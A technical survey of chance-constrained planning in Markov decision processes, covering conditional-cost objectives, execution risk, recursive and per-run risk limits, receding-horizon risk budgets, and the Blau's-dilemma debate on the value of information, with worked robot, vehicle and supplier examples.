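For the parcel robot, let u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which lies between 0 and 1. Refusing a job has a utility of 1, the long route has a utility of 0.135 + K, and the short route has a utility of 0.368 + 0.95K. With K = 0.5, the robot refuses every job. It takes the short route when K is between about 0.67 and 4.65, and the long route when K is higher. As with a penalty, the probability of success jumps from 0 to 0.95 to 1 as K increases, and no value of K makes it 0.98.

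K does give a guarantee that holds for any MDP. If some policy succeeds with probability P, Freire and Delgado prove that GUBS can prefer a policy with a lower success probability P′ only if

P′ / P > K / (U_max − U_min + K).

With utilities between 0 and 1 and K above 89, for example, GUBS never ranks a policy that succeeds with probability 0.89 above one that succeeds with probability 0.90, even if the first has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 1,000. The guarantee can be loose. With K = 1 and a route that is certain to succeed, it guarantees a success probability of only 0.5, but in simulated river crossings the policies succeeded with probability above 0.96.

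Rearranging the inequality gives a value of K that is large enough for any threshold p below the highest achievable success probability P*:

K ≥ p (U_max − U_min) / (P* − p).

For the parcel robot with p = 0.9, this gives K = 9. The robot then always takes the long route, although the short route would also meet the threshold at half the cost. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) derives a formula of this kind. On two benchmarks, the paper's method found policies with much lower expected costs than i-dual, a planner that uses a high penalty to put success first. The method also avoided the deliberate failures of the chance-constrained method, in which giving up has no cost.

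### Counting only successful runs

Another approach keeps the threshold but measures cost only over the runs that succeed:

minimise E[cost | success] over all policies, subject to P(success) ≥ p.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel motivate this conditional cost with drones that fight a wildfire. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, its flight did nothing to put out the fire. The operator cares how often drones arrive and how long the successful ones take. In their example with two policies, the safe one now has a cost of 20 and the risky one a cost of 25, so the planner chooses the safe one.

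For the parcel robot with only the long route, the conditional cost is 20 whether it refuses 2% of jobs or none. Refusing jobs no longer lowers this cost, but both policies are optimal, so a planner should break ties in favour of the higher success probability.

The expected cost given success is E[cost | success] = V / P, where P is the probability of success and V is the expected cost when failed runs count as 0. An ordinary linear program for a constrained MDP cannot minimise this ratio directly. The best action can also depend on the cost already accumulated in the run.

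Roche and colleagues show this with a single state and two actions. The first costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, and if it fails the agent can try again. The second costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6, but if it fails the agent is stuck in a dead end. Suppose the threshold is 0.64. Trying the first action once and then switching to the second succeeds with exactly this probability, at a conditional cost of 5.84. A policy that ignores past cost must choose between the actions with the same probabilities every time, and its lowest achievable conditional cost is 6.13.

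Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Add the cost spent so far, r, to each state. All costs are positive whole numbers, and a run that would exceed a fixed budget B counts as a failure.
2. Start with a guess λ for the conditional cost, such as B.
3. Look for a policy that meets the threshold and minimises V − λP. To do this, choose a multiplier μ for the threshold, set Λ = λ + μ and minimise V − ΛP. Raise μ if the policy succeeds too rarely and lower it otherwise.
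4. For each Λ, find the best policy by working backwards from the highest values of r. A run that reaches the goal with a last step of cost c has a terminal cost of r + c − Λ. A failed run has a terminal cost of 0, and no other step has a cost.
5. If the threshold binds, mix the policies just below and just above it so that the success probability is exactly p.
6. Replace λ with V / P for the resulting policy and repeat from step 3 until λ stops changing.

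Dinkelbach's method replaces the ratio with V − λP. If λ is the lowest achievable conditional cost, the minimum of V − λP is 0, because a negative value would mean that some policy had a ratio below λ.

For the parcel robot with both routes and p = 0.98, the long route has P = 1 and V = 20, and the short route has P = 0.95 and V = 9.5. Starting from λ = 20, the first pass returns a policy that takes the short route in 40% of runs. This policy has V = 15.8 and P = 0.98, so the new λ is 16.12. The second pass returns the same policy and the algorithm stops. The two routes are equally good at Λ = 210, where 20 − Λ = 9.5 − 0.95Λ.

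### Results on Tireworld, River and a moving robot

Roche and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard planning problems. In Triangle Tireworld, a car crosses a triangular grid and may get a flat tyre after each move. Spare tyres are available along the longer route, which follows the border, and a flat tyre without a spare ends the run. In River, an agent can cross by a distant bridge or swim, but if it swims, the current may carry it towards a waterfall.

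They compared the algorithm with S3P and with a linear program that minimises expected cost plus a failure penalty. For the linear program, they tried penalties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept the best result at each threshold. The table shows how much each method reduced the conditional cost relative to S3P, over 20 evenly spaced thresholds.

| Problem | Conditional cost, S3P | Average reduction, penalty | Average reduction, conditional cost | Largest reduction, conditional cost |
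|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, 25 rows, flat probability 0.2 | 63.2 | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, flat probability 0.3 | 72.4 | 1% | 15% | 47% |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, flat probability 0.5 | 91.0 | 0% | 10% | 28% |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, flat probability 0.3, extra spares | 47.1 | 7% | 17% | 40% |
| River, 30 by 35 | 96.0 | 33% | 45% | 60% |
| River, 35 by 35, current 0.4 | 101.0 | 0% | 23% | 45% |

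The algorithm solved every problem in under five seconds, even when adding the accumulated cost raised the number of states from 3,300 to about 1.5 million. The comparison favours the algorithm because neither of the other methods minimises conditional cost. The averages also include very low thresholds that few operators would accept.

On the Tireworld problem with extra spares, the success probability under conditional cost stayed close to the threshold at every setting. Under the linear program, it depended mainly on the penalty. With a penalty of 100 the car always reached the goal, and with a penalty of 50 it succeeded with probability of about 0.94 even when the threshold was only 0.15. Conditional cost therefore lets the operator control the success probability directly, but the policy still uses up nearly all of the permitted failure probability.

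At a threshold of 0.02, both methods found policies that succeed in 2% of runs. The average cost of a successful run was 28.4 with the new algorithm and 39.8 with the linear program. Extra caution can't explain the difference, because the success probabilities are equal. Since 98% of the linear program's runs failed, lowering the cost of the rare successes would have done little for its objective. No one would want a car that fails that often, so the comparison explains the difference between the objectives better than it measures practical benefit.

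*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) had already posed the same problem and tested it on a simulated robot that must pass two obstacles. When the planner put success first, the robot usually made a wide detour, at an average cost of 19.34 over successful runs, and collided 9 times in 100,000 runs. With a permitted failure probability of 0.05, it took a shorter, riskier path more often. The average cost fell to 16.10 and collisions rose to 3,014. This is about 3% of runs, below the permitted 5%, partly because Otsubo's planner overestimates the failure probability. It discounts each step by a factor of 0.999, so a success after 16 steps counts as about 1.6% of a failure.

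### How conditional cost abandons expensive runs

The terminal cost r + c − Λ gives the agent a new reason to fail. A failed run has a terminal cost of 0, so once a run's total cost exceeds Λ, success is worse than failure, and the agent should fail on purpose if it still can.

Suppose the long route usually costs 20, but in one run out of ten the robot finds a locked door near the end, and going around it brings the total to 60. If the robot always delivers, its conditional cost is 24. With Δ = 0.02, the optimal policy abandons the parcel in a fifth of the runs with a locked door, which lowers the conditional cost to 23.27. With Δ = 0.10, it abandons the parcel every time the door is locked, which lowers the conditional cost to 20. The conditional cost falls only because the average no longer includes the slowest deliveries.

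The decision also depends on the money or time the robot has already spent. Suppose Λ = 30 and two robots stand at the same place, each 5 away from the goal. The first has spent 10 and would finish with a terminal cost of 15 − 30 = −15, so it delivers. The second has spent 30 and would finish with a terminal cost of 35 − 30 = 5, so it gives up. A planner that minimised ordinary expected cost would treat the robots alike, because their remaining work is identical.

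In Roche and colleagues' model, a run that exceeds the budget B also counts as a failure, so an agent can fail on purpose without finding a dead end by wandering until the budget runs out. Otsubo's algorithm for conditional cost explicitly switches the robot to a policy that minimises its probability of reaching the goal once a run's total cost passes a large fixed value.

The opposite happens when the aim is to maximise a conditional reward. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of terminal value and proves that once a run has collected enough reward, the best policy maximises its probability of success. Such policies are hard to compute because the best choice in one state can depend on rewards that can no longer be reached from it. In one example, a coin toss leads either to a fixed reward or to a state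 where the agent can gamble for more. The best number of gambles is two more than the fixed reward, although an agent in the gambling state can no longer obtain that reward. Deciding whether the conditional reward can exceed a given value is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

GUBS also avoids abandoning expensive runs. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) proves that, with an exponential utility, the optimal policy maximises the probability of success once the accumulated cost passes a certain point. By then, further cost barely reduces utility, while success still adds K.

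Conditional cost also ignores how bad a failure is. In a second test, Otsubo raised the cost of hitting a wall from 1 to 100. The policy that minimised conditional cost hit the wall 264 times in 100,000 runs. A policy that also counted the cost of failed runs never hit the wall, but it hit the obstacles more often (3,083 times, compared with 2,692) and its successful runs had a higher average cost (16.28, compared with 16.09).

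Minimising V − ΛP gives the same policy as minimising V + Λ(1 − P), which assigns every failed run a total cost of Λ regardless of when it fails. To prevent abandonment, an engineer can instead fix this total at B or more and keep the chance constraint. No successful run can cost more than B, so giving up never reduces the cost. With B = 100, the robot at the locked door always completes its delivery at a cost of 60, and the robot with two routes still takes the short one in 40% of runs when Δ = 0.02. But if B is above 210, the second robot always takes the long route and leaves its risk budget unused.

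## Holding the limit while the policy runs

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure as assessed at the start of a run, averaged over everything that may follow. A policy can therefore far exceed the limit in some situations if it stays below it in others. This can happen even when failing no longer lowers the policy's cost.

### Execution risk

The parcel robot's corridor is blocked in one run out of ten. Its total failure probability is 0.02, all of it from the blocked runs. Once the robot has seen the blockage, its probability of failing is therefore 0.2, ten times the limit.

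The probability of failing from now on, given what has happened so far, is the execution risk. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, define it for any history h that does not yet contain a failure:

er(h) = P(the run enters a failure state after h | h, π).

At the start, er equals the policy's total failure probability. Each observation can then change it. If the policy takes action a after h, and outcome o has probability P(o), then

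er(h) = Σ P(o) er(h, a, o), summing over o,

where an outcome that is itself a failure counts as 1. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) calculates the risk of a plan in a similar way, by compounding the failure probabilities of its successive actions.

The current execution risk is therefore the average of its possible next values, so if one observation lowers it, another must raise it. Sometimes the risk rises because the failure has happened, and sometimes because the agent observes a warning, such as the blocked corridor, while it can still choose a safer action.

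### How the limit changes after an observation

Rearranging the average shows how much risk the agent may still take. If outcome o occurs, the rest of the policy may fail with probability at most

Δₒ = (Δ − Σ P(o′) er(h, a, o′)) / P(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o′ that did not occur.

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the limit on failure probability is 0.6 and the first action leads to failure with probability 0.5. If the agent survives, its new limit is (0.6 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.2. It has to be more careful after surviving because the failed runs have already used 0.5 of the permitted 0.6.

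An observation can also loosen the limit. When the parcel robot finds the corridor blocked, its limit rises from 0.02 to (0.02 − 0.9 × 0) / 0.1 = 0.2, because its policy would have taken no risk in an open corridor. If the policy would have taken a risk of 0.01 there, the limit at the blocked corridor would be only (0.02 − 0.9 × 0.01) / 0.1 = 0.11.

### Why Bellman's principle fails

Bellman's principle of optimality states that every part of an optimal policy is optimal for the situation where it begins. Dynamic programming relies on this when it works backwards and chooses the best action in each state separately. The principle fails under a chance constraint because the best continuation also depends on branches that did not occur. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, describe the same difficulty for limits on the probability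 of being in each state at each step. Such limits link the decisions in different states, so working backwards may produce a policy that violates them.

Fixing the penalty λ on failure restores the principle that the best action in a state depends only on what can follow it. A robot that replans can therefore stick to its original policy by keeping the same λ. It needs the updated limit only to choose between two actions that are equally good under that penalty.

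Other planners update the limit at each step. In the RAMCP algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues, the linear program that chooses the next action also sets a risk limit for each possible observation. The limit for the observation the agent then makes applies to the next step. If no policy found by the search can meet the limit, RAMCP minimises risk from then on and can report that it has done so.

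RAlph, the algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues, uses the lowest achievable risk as its estimate for each branch that did not occur. In the formula above, this estimate can let two branches use the same part of the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.02 and two observations are equally likely, each followed by a choice between a safe and a risky action. If each branch's limit is calculated as if the policy would choose the safe action in the other, both branches get a limit of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and the policy can fail with probability 0.04 overall.

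RAlph has no formal guarantee, but it stayed within its limit on every benchmark. In a maze with 1,136 states and a limit of 0.1, it failed in 0.1% of runs. RAMCP failed in 65% of runs in the same maze because it was too slow to find a good policy in the time available.

Ayton and Williams avoid the dependence between branches by imposing a condition on each history separately. If every failure-free history that a policy can produce meets the condition, the whole policy meets the limit, so the planner can search each branch on its own. The condition is stricter than necessary, and on problems small enough to solve exactly, it made policies a few percent worse on average. But it let the planner handle a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes.

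### A rover that damages itself in half of its runs

Averaging over branches can lead to behaviour that few operators would expect. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected cost may be at most 5. A limit on failure probability is the same kind of constraint, with a cost of 1 for each failed run.

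In a simplified version, the rover can take a cautious action at the start, with a reward of 10 and an expected damage of 5, or it can approach the tunnels and use a sensor that detects rocks correctly with probability 0.8. The expected damage in tunnel A is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it reports none. The two readings are equally likely, so entering tunnel A regardless of the reading has an expected damage of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. This policy is optimal because its reward is 12.

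In half of all runs, the rover therefore receives a warning and enters tunnel A anyway, although another action would keep the expected damage within 5. The policy still meets the limit because the expected damage is 8 in these runs and 2 in the others, which averages to 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

If the rover replanned after the warning with the same limit of 5, it would avoid tunnel A, but then it should not have approached the tunnels at all. In simulations, a planner that recomputed its policy at every step earned an average reward of 6.12, compared with 10 for the cautious action.

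Requiring a deterministic policy would not help the rover, whose policy already takes one fixed action after each reading. The randomness comes from the cave and the sensor, and banning random choices prevents only the violations that those choices cause. For example, once the parcel robot randomly picks the short route, its execution risk is 0.05, above its limit of 0.02, even though the long route is still open. A ban would prevent this, but it can also reduce the reward. In one of Chatterjee and colleagues' maze tests, the average reward was 645 for deterministic policies and 1,167 for randomised ones.

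Whether the rover's behaviour is a fault depends on the purpose of the limit. An operator who runs hundreds of rovers and pays for the total damage gets more reward from this behaviour for the same average damage, but an operator with a single rover and a new warning has no other runs to offset this one.

### Applying the limit after every observation

Ho and colleagues propose a recursive constraint. After every history h that the policy can produce, it requires

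W(h) + V(h) ≤ c,

where W(h) is the expected damage of the actions taken so far, V(h) is the expected damage still to come and c is the original limit. In other words, the agent starts with an allowance of c and subtracts the expected damage of each action. Its expected further damage may never exceed what remains.

When the rover receives the warning, its allowance is still 5, so it cannot enter tunnel A, where the expected damage is 8. Approaching the tunnels and entering A only after a favourable reading would earn a reward of about 6. The best permitted policy is to take the cautious action, which earns 10 but gives up the sensor reading.

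If at least one policy satisfies this constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal. Bellman's principle also holds again if the state includes the remaining allowance.

In this example, the constraint lowers the reward from 12 to 10 and leaves the average damage at 5. It only prevents the rover from continuing when the expected damage is 8. The table compares three planners on four test problems. The first applies the limit only at the start, the second does the same but replans at every step, and the third is ARCS, which Ho and colleagues designed for the recursive constraint. Each cell gives the average reward and the share of runs that exceeded the allowance.

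| Problem | Limit at the start | Limit at the start, replanning | Recursive constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, smaller map | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, larger map | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The first two planners were not designed to respect the allowance, so their violations show how common this behaviour is, not that they failed at their task. The constraint also does not account for all of the lost reward. On the smaller rock-sampling map, with a limit too loose to matter, ARCS earned 14.9, while a planner without constraints earned 23.9 in the same computing time. ARCS searches more slowly, which probably also lowers its reward when the limit does matter.

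When the limit is on failure probability, an action's expected damage is the probability that it causes a failure. The recursive constraint then requires the risks of all actions in any single run to add up to at most Δ. With Δ = 0.02, the parcel robot can never take the short route, so its cost rises from 16 to 20 and it leaves its risk budget unused. At the blocked corridor, it may take a risk of only 0.02 instead of 0.2.

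The constraint can also make a solvable problem unsolvable. If every way around the blockage fails with probability 0.05, no policy satisfies the recursive constraint, although the blockage would add only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the total failure probability. The engineer then needs a fallback, such as minimising the risk on that branch.

### A fresh budget for every new plan

Many robots plan a few steps ahead, take the first step, observe the result and plan again, rather than computing a complete policy in advance. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. Ayton and Williams note that such a planner can keep each short plan within the limit without guaranteeing anything about the whole run, because it does not count the risk of later actions.

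Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show how large the excess can be. Suppose a task takes T steps and may fail with probability at most Δ. The planner looks N steps ahead, so it seems reasonable to give each plan a proportional share of the budget, ΔN / T. But a plan can assign its whole share to the first step and schedule only safe actions afterwards. The robot carries out only that first step. The next plan then receives a full share and can spend it on its own first step. Over T steps, the summed risk can reach

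T × ΔN / T = ΔN,

which is N times the limit.

Their example is a car on a racetrack with two sharp curves and a limit of 0.1 on the probability of a crash. Both curves are safe at 70 miles per hour. Taking the first curve at 100 carries a 0.1 probability of a crash, as does taking the second at 90. The first plan sets speeds of 100 and 70, which uses the whole limit on the first curve. If the car gets through, the planner starts again with a limit of 0.1 and raises the second speed to 90. The overall probability of a crash is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, although each plan respected the limit.

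The excess grows with the planning horizon. With T = 100, N = 20 and Δ = 0.01, each plan may take a risk of 0.002. A robot that takes this risk at every step fails with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.18.

The formula for updating the limit would prevent this. After the first curve, the car's remaining limit is (0.1 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0, so it has to take the second curve at 70.

### Keeping a running account of risk

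Huang and colleagues start from a limit that can grow with time, which they call an interval risk bound:

P(collision by step T) ≤ ρ₀ + δT.

Here ρ₀ is a fixed amount and δ is an amount per step. δ can be zero for a single task. For a vehicle in continuous service, ρ₀ can be zero and δ can set the permitted number of collisions per million steps.

Their planner keeps an account of the remaining risk:

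1. Set the account to ρ₀.
2. Find the cheapest controls for the next N steps. At each of these steps, add the probability of a collision to the probability of a collision during an emergency stop from there. The total over all N steps may not exceed the account.
3. If such a plan exists, subtract the collision risk of its first control and the risk of an emergency stop immediately afterwards. Then carry out the first control.
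4. If no such plan exists, brake as hard as possible, or stay still if the vehicle has already stopped.
5. Add δ to the account, observe the other vehicles and repeat from step 2.

The planner can always make an emergency stop without exceeding the bound on collision probability, because it has subtracted the stop's risk in advance. Each subtraction covers the risk of a collision during the next step and the risk of one during an emergency stop if the planner then finds no acceptable plan. By induction, the total collision probability stays within the bound as long as an acceptable plan exists at the start.

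The planner calculates the risk of the first control without relying on future observations. For later steps, it may use more optimistic forecasts, because it will recalculate their risk before acting on them. This makes the plans less cautious without weakening the guarantee.

The method still overestimates risk because it keeps counting the risk of emergency stops that never happen against the limit. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a collision. A stationary vehicle counts as safe even if another vehicle hits it, which may be acceptable in a truck yard but not on a railway crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it would need a different contingency plan.

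### Tests with simulated and real trucks

In their first simulation, Huang and colleagues had a vehicle the size of a bus cross the path of another that was turning left at a T-junction. The limit was 0.01 for the whole task, and the replanning methods computed a new plan every second. Each method completed 1,000 runs.

| Method | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no replanning | 0.7% | 24.68 |
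| Fresh budget, cautious forecasts | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Fresh budget, optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Running account | 1.0% | 24.02 |

With the running account, the vehicle used the whole budget, as a policy that minimises cost usually does. The fresh budget with cautious forecasts did not produce the excess that the proof allows, because the scenario had no second hazard on which the vehicle could use a renewed budget. The planner with optimistic forecasts had 15 collisions where the limit allows 10 on average, but the reported uncertainty is about 4, so this is only weak evidence that it exceeded the limit.

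The running account lowered the cost by 0.6% compared with the fresh budget and cautious forecasts, but raised the number of collisions from about 1 to 10. Both methods met the limit. An operator who wants more safety than the limit requires would prefer the fresh budget here, although its guarantee is weaker.

The second simulation used three tractor-trailers and a limit of one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate with roughly one collision per year of operation. The running account reduced the cost by 9.6% compared with the fresh budget and cautious forecasts. No method had a collision in 1,000 runs, but that is far too few runs to check such a strict limit.

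They also ran the planner on a real 12-tonne truck, with simulated vehicles around it. The truck turned into an aisle while an oncoming tractor-trailer either went straight or turned left. The planner stayed within its permitted failure probability, and when the tractor-trailer turned left, the planner used most of that probability at the turning point.

In this test, ρ₀ was 10⁻⁵, δ was 10⁻⁶, and the planner made 20 new plans per second. If it adds δ with each new plan, as the algorithm specifies, the permitted collision probability grows by 0.072 per hour. This increase hardly matters for one short manoeuvre, but it would be far too much for a working day. Anyone who sets δ should multiply it by the number of planning steps in the vehicle's actual period of use.

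### Limits that hold on every run

The running account limits the risk the agent takes in each run, but the resulting harm can still vary from run to run. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) limit the harm itself in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions. "Left" earns 1 unit of reward, causes 1 unit of damage and lets the agent choose again. "Right" ends the run.

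If no run may have more than 5 units of damage, the best policy chooses left five times and then right, so every run has exactly 5 units of damage and 5 of reward. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, a policy can instead choose left with probability 5/6 every time. Its average damage and reward are also 5, but a sixth of its runs end with no damage, a third have more than 5 units and about one in 46 has more than 20.

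Choosing left exactly five times also satisfies the limit on expected damage, with the same expected reward and without this variation. But standard methods look for a policy that depends only on the current state. This example has only one state with a choice, so such a policy cannot take into account how many times it has already chosen left, and has to randomise.

A limit on every run therefore requires memory. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget k to the state and calculate the smallest budget with which each action is safe:

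k*(s, a) = max { d(s, a, s′) + min k*(s′, a′) }.

The maximum runs over every possible next state s′ after action a, and the minimum over the actions a′ available there. The term d is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly gives k*. The agent may take an action only if k*(s, a) ≤ k. In the example, left needs a budget of 1 and right needs 0, so the agent can choose left until its budget runs out.

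The calculation uses only whether each transition is possible, not how probable it is. This makes k* easier to learn from data than an optimal policy, because the agent has to see each possible transition only once. But a very rare transition counts as much as a common one. If a robot's wheels can slip on any route, however rarely, no policy can guarantee that the robot never falls.

Limits on every run therefore suit damage that builds up in small amounts and that the agent can stop, such as wear on a rover's wheels. In the Mars landing, every policy had some probability of a crash, so a limit of zero crashes on every run would rule out landing.

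## Deciding whether new information should change the limit

An observation can raise a policy's probability of failing well above its limit. If the limit is then applied again to the new probability, the policy has to change, and the change may cost so much that the planner would have done better without the observation. Between 1974 and 1987, contributors to the journal *Management Science* disagreed about whether this problem comes from misapplying chance constraints or from a defect in the constraints themselves.

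### Free information that raises the cost

Decision analysts value information by comparing the best expected result with it and without it. For a net benefit NB that depends on the action and on uncertain facts, Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, writes the expected value of perfect information as

EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB],

where both maxima are over actions. The first term cannot be smaller than the second, because the best action in each case is at least as good as any fixed action. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) treats EVPI as an upper bound on what a survey is worth. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from something less complete, such as a forecast, and it normally lies between 0 and EVPI.

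*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is negative and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is lower still, so learning more makes the expected result worse. This happens when an analyst applies ordinary decision analysis to a chance-constrained problem. The analyst first finds the cheapest plan that meets the threshold under the original probabilities. Then, for each thing the planner might learn, the analyst updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and finds the cheapest plan that meets the same threshold. Finally, the analyst averages the costs of these updated plans.

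For example, suppose a supplier faces low demand with probability 0.95 and high demand with probability 0.05. Preparing for low demand costs 1 and fails if demand is high. Preparing for high demand costs 10 and always succeeds. Preparing nothing costs 0 and always fails. The supplier must meet demand with probability at least 0.95 and does not choose at random. Without further information, it prepares for low demand at a cost of 1, which uses the whole risk budget of 0.05.

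Now suppose the supplier learns the demand before preparing. If the 95% requirement must hold at each demand level, the supplier has to prepare for high demand whenever demand is high. Its expected cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 1 − 1.45 = −0.45.

A partial forecast raises the expected cost by less. Suppose a warning comes before 60% of high demands and never before a low one. After a warning, which has probability 0.03, the supplier must prepare for high demand. Without a warning, the probability of high demand falls to about 0.02, and preparing for low demand is enough. The expected cost is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 1.27, so EVSI is −0.27 and the order is the same as Blau's.

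The costs are different if the 95% requirement applies only to the whole plan, judged before any information arrives. The supplier can then do nothing after a warning, or whenever it knows demand is high, and still succeed with probability 0.95.

| Information | Cost if the 95% must hold after the information | Cost if the 95% is judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast that catches 60% of high demands | 1.27 | 0.97 |
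| Demand known | 1.45 | 0.95 |

In the last column information has its usual positive value, but the supplier knowingly serves nobody when demand is high.

The effect remains even if the supplier can randomise. It could then leave 5% of each kind of demand unserved, at a cost of 0.95 × 1.45 ≈ 1.38, which is still more than 1.

The problem arises because the uninformed plan saturates the limit. It fails with probability exactly 0.05, so any information that bears on failure raises its execution risk above the limit in some cases. Under a 99% requirement, the same information would be valuable, because the uninformed supplier would have to prepare for high demand at a cost of 10, and learning the demand would save 8.55.

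The supplier with a cost of 1.45 never fails, so the extra 0.45 also removes a failure probability of 0.05. Without information, removing the same 0.05 costs 9, twenty times as much. An EVPI of −0.45 includes the extra cost but not the reduction in failure probability.

### The exchange in *Management Science*

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, divided the dilemma into two parts: the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is less than the expected value of sample information (EVSI), and both are negative. They complained that Blau only sketched his wider objections, which concerned the contrast between Bayesian and classical statistics. They argued that critics of chance constraints had analysed their own examples wrongly, and repeated this charge eight years later.

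Such an error could come from switching between two kinds of chance constraint that Charnes and Cooper distinguished in their 1972 survey. A total constraint averages over everything the planner may observe, while a conditional constraint must hold given what the planner has observed. Charnes and colleagues also described "clairvoyant" decision rules, which may depend on every random quantity, as a way to value information. A clairvoyant supplier under a total constraint pays 0.95, so information is worth 0.05. The value becomes negative only if the analyst switches to a conditional constraint when the information arrives, and so compares two different problems.

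This does not settle which constraint the supplier should have. Before any information arrives, the two constraints are identical, and "meet demand with probability 0.95" describes both. Charnes and colleagues also considered it an advantage that a chance-constrained plan can leave its exceptional situations unspecified, but once the supplier learns the demand, it knows exactly which situation its plan does not provide for.

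*On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) compared the optimal values of such programs under different assumptions about what the planner knows.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, made a broader criticism, calling chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can take corrective action, at a cost, once the uncertain quantities are known. The heating-oil shortages at Standard Oil of New Jersey had required such action, through extraordinary measures outside the company's control. They argued that a chance-constrained model can be mathematically equivalent to a recourse model without being economically equivalent, and that the change of model loses much of the practical usefulness.

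Suppose we add recourse to the demand example, so that each failure to meet demand costs a further 100. The uninformed supplier still prepares for low demand, but its expected cost is now 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. The informed supplier always prepares for the actual demand and pays 1.45. It behaves as it did when the 95% had to hold in each case, but the information is now worth 4.55 instead of −0.45 because the failures it prevents have a cost.

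In *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983), Charnes and Cooper replied that their critics had contrived a very simple example to condemn the whole method, and had analysed that example wrongly. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and Thompson called this issue tangential and stood by their conclusions.

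In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) considered a planner who knows the form of a probability distribution but not its parameters, and who can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan assumed a utility function for the chance-constrained problem and found no anomaly in the value of information. In *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, LaValle (1987) objected that the utility function creates a new problem that is not equivalent to the original. Finding no anomaly in the new problem therefore cannot refute Blau's example, which concerns the original.

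Part of this dispute was technical. According to Jagannathan's *Response* (1987), LaValle claimed that the utility function must be linear in one of its arguments, which would have invalidated the results on chance constraints. Jagannathan gave a counterexample to the result behind this claim. Even if the counterexample is right, it does not by itself show the two problems are equivalent, so LaValle's main objection may still hold. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), Nau reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

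Charnes and Cooper thus blamed the analysis of the examples, while LaValle held that a chance-constrained problem differs from a utility problem and that Blau's anomaly still stands. Both can be right, because a total constraint removes the negative value of information, but a planner with a fixed threshold still does not weigh cost against reliability as expected utility theory requires.

### Why a fixed threshold conflicts with expected utility

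Expected-utility theory assigns a number to each outcome and ranks plans by the average. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, studied investors who maximise expected wealth while limiting the probability of ruin. If the limit is fixed, no gain in expected wealth can compensate for exceeding it, even slightly. Arzac points out that this contradicts the theory's continuity and independence axioms, and credits Borch with observing that no utility function can represent such preferences.

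Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under the 95% requirement, the supplier ranks preparing for low demand (A) above preparing for high demand (B), and both above preparing nothing (C). Any lottery that gives C a chance, however small, brings the success probability below 0.95 and so ranks below B. Without C, the lottery is just A, which ranks above B, so no lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

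Independence requires that mixing two plans with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, does not change how they are ranked. Suppose a strike stops all deliveries with probability 0.04, whatever the supplier has prepared. Preparing for low demand then succeeds with probability 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, and preparing for high demand succeeds with probability 0.96. Only preparing for high demand meets the requirement, so the supplier must switch to the expensive plan because of an event its preparations cannot affect.

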